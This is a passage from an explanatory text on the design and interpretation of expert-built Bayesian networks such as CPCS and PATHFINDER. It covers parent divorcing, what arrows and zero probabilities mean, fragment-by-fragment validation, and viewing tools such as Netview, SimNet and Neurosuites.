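Builders can also add nodes purely to shrink tables, a technique known as *parent divorcing*. The table for a true-or-false node with six true-or-false parents has 64 rows. If we put one new true-or-false node between it and the first three parents, and another between it and the last three, the three tables together have 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 rows. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) draws on earlier work on this technique. If the first three parents are all liver diseases, the new node might mean "some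 liver disease" and be easy to understand. If they have nothing in common, the builder still has fewer numbers to supply, but an expert may not know how to judge them.

### What an arrow or a zero means

Most arrows in CPCS represent causation, leading from diseases through intermediate states to findings. But the network also has arrows from predisposing factors to diseases, and it uses the same kind of relation, a noisy-MAX, for them. If old age were one of these factors, its number would be the probability that age produces the disease by itself. A doctor would more naturally think of age as making other causes more likely to produce the disease, which a noisy-MAX can't represent.

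PATHFINDER's arrows have a wider range of meanings. Many arrows from the disease node are causal, because a disease changes the tissue. Others come partly from definitions. Pathologists diagnose one type of lymphoma only if certain clusters of clear cells are present, so the arrow from that disease to those clusters partly describes how pathologists use the disease's name. The arrows between features represent statistical dependence, and their direction was partly a matter of convenience. Once Nathwani had drawn an arrow from one feature to another, the software did not allow him to reverse it when he compared a different pair of diseases.

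The rules for reading independence from a graph still work for all the arrows, but a reader who assumed that every arrow meant "causes" would misread a good part of the network.

The same is true of the zeros in the tables. Some mean that a combination is impossible by definition. In an early version of PATHFINDER, Nathwani also gave zero to features that were unlikely in a disease but possible. Others are only placeholders. According to the network, cat scratch disease always produces some necrosis, so the probabilities of another feature given cat scratch disease *without* necrosis never matter. Heckerman and Nathwani filled such rows with zeros by convention. In bnlearn's corrected networks, every row adds up to one, so any placeholder row must now contain other numbers, which a reader could mistake for an expert's opinion.

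### Checking one fragment at a time

Experts could check a large network one small piece at a time, without understanding the whole network at once. This seems a fair way to test decomposability, which only requires the parts to have meanings.

PATHFINDER shows that the method can work well. In 1986, Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw the whole network directly and failed, because Nathwani was uncomfortable judging some of the dependencies across so many diseases. Heckerman then asked him for easier judgments. Nathwani linked diseases that a pathologist might confuse, which took three hours. For each linked pair, he drew a small network containing only the features that help tell the two apart. For two forms of Hodgkin's disease, there were four. Software then combined the small networks into the full one. This stage took 32 hours.

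Most of the fragments were small, but the drawing of the largest, which compares two lymphomas, shows 16 features and omits others. It was harder to show that the combined network was faithful to the fragments. Heckerman proved that it would be under several conditions, including that no probability was zero. PATHFINDER has many zeros, so Nathwani had to check the full network himself. This took over eight hours, and he called it "quite painful". Heckerman concedes that this is not an adequate solution in general, because an expert who struggles to compose a whole network shouldn't be expected to validate it.

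Edits can also affect parts of the network outside the fragment being viewed. If an expert later decides that cat scratch disease can occur without necrosis, the placeholder row in the other feature's table needs real probabilities. Heckerman reports that he and Nathwani made several errors when they changed probabilities late in the project, despite trying to avoid them. The leak and the TOTAL 100% node cause a similar problem, because each makes a number's meaning depend on parts of the network that may not be on the screen.

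Heckerman was optimistic that experts' networks would remain manageable, because the limits of human memory force experts to assert that many things are independent, "whether or not these assertions actually hold". This makes the networks easier to read, but it also makes a missing arrow ambiguous. The expert may have considered two features and judged them independent, or may have had too much else in mind to consider the link.

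### Tools for viewing large networks

Pradhan and colleagues found CPCS very hard to edit with existing software, mainly because the software could only show a fixed drawing. They built a viewer called Netview, in which a user can select a node and view only its causes, only its effects, or both. The user can also filter the network by labels such as "symptom", "lab finding" and "liver disease" before showing it to the right specialist. Netview colours the nodes and arrows that have changed between versions.

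One of their examples starts from an infection of the bile ducts. In the full network, an enlarged liver has several possible causes, but in the extracted part the infection is the only one. Someone who saw only this part might think the model omits other liver diseases, when the leak actually covers them. A viewer could reduce this risk by listing the causes that each leak currently covers.

SimNet, the program that Heckerman wrote for PATHFINDER, let the expert hide or reveal groups of diseases within a partition. It could also highlight every pair of diseases that a feature helped to distinguish. Nathwani occasionally forgot why he had included a feature, but when he saw the highlighted pairs, he remembered immediately and went on to estimate its probabilities. Even the person who gave a node its meaning may need more than a good name to recall it.

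Later tools handle much larger graphs. *Visualization and interpretation in large Bayesian networks* (Paniego Blanco, 2019) adds several to Neurosuites, a web application for neuroscience, for exploring gene networks with tens of thousands of nodes. The software can enlarge the nodes with the most neighbours, or those that lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. It can also colour groups of closely connected nodes, check whether two nodes are d-separated, and rank the other nodes by how much their distributions change after the user enters a finding.

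This ranking is particularly useful in large networks, where the user would otherwise have to check each node for changes. The other displays need more care, because a large circle means that a node has many connections, which may have little to do with its importance to a biologist. A coloured group may also not correspond to anything a specialist has a name for. These tools help people navigate a network, but someone who knows the subject still has to say what the nodes mean.
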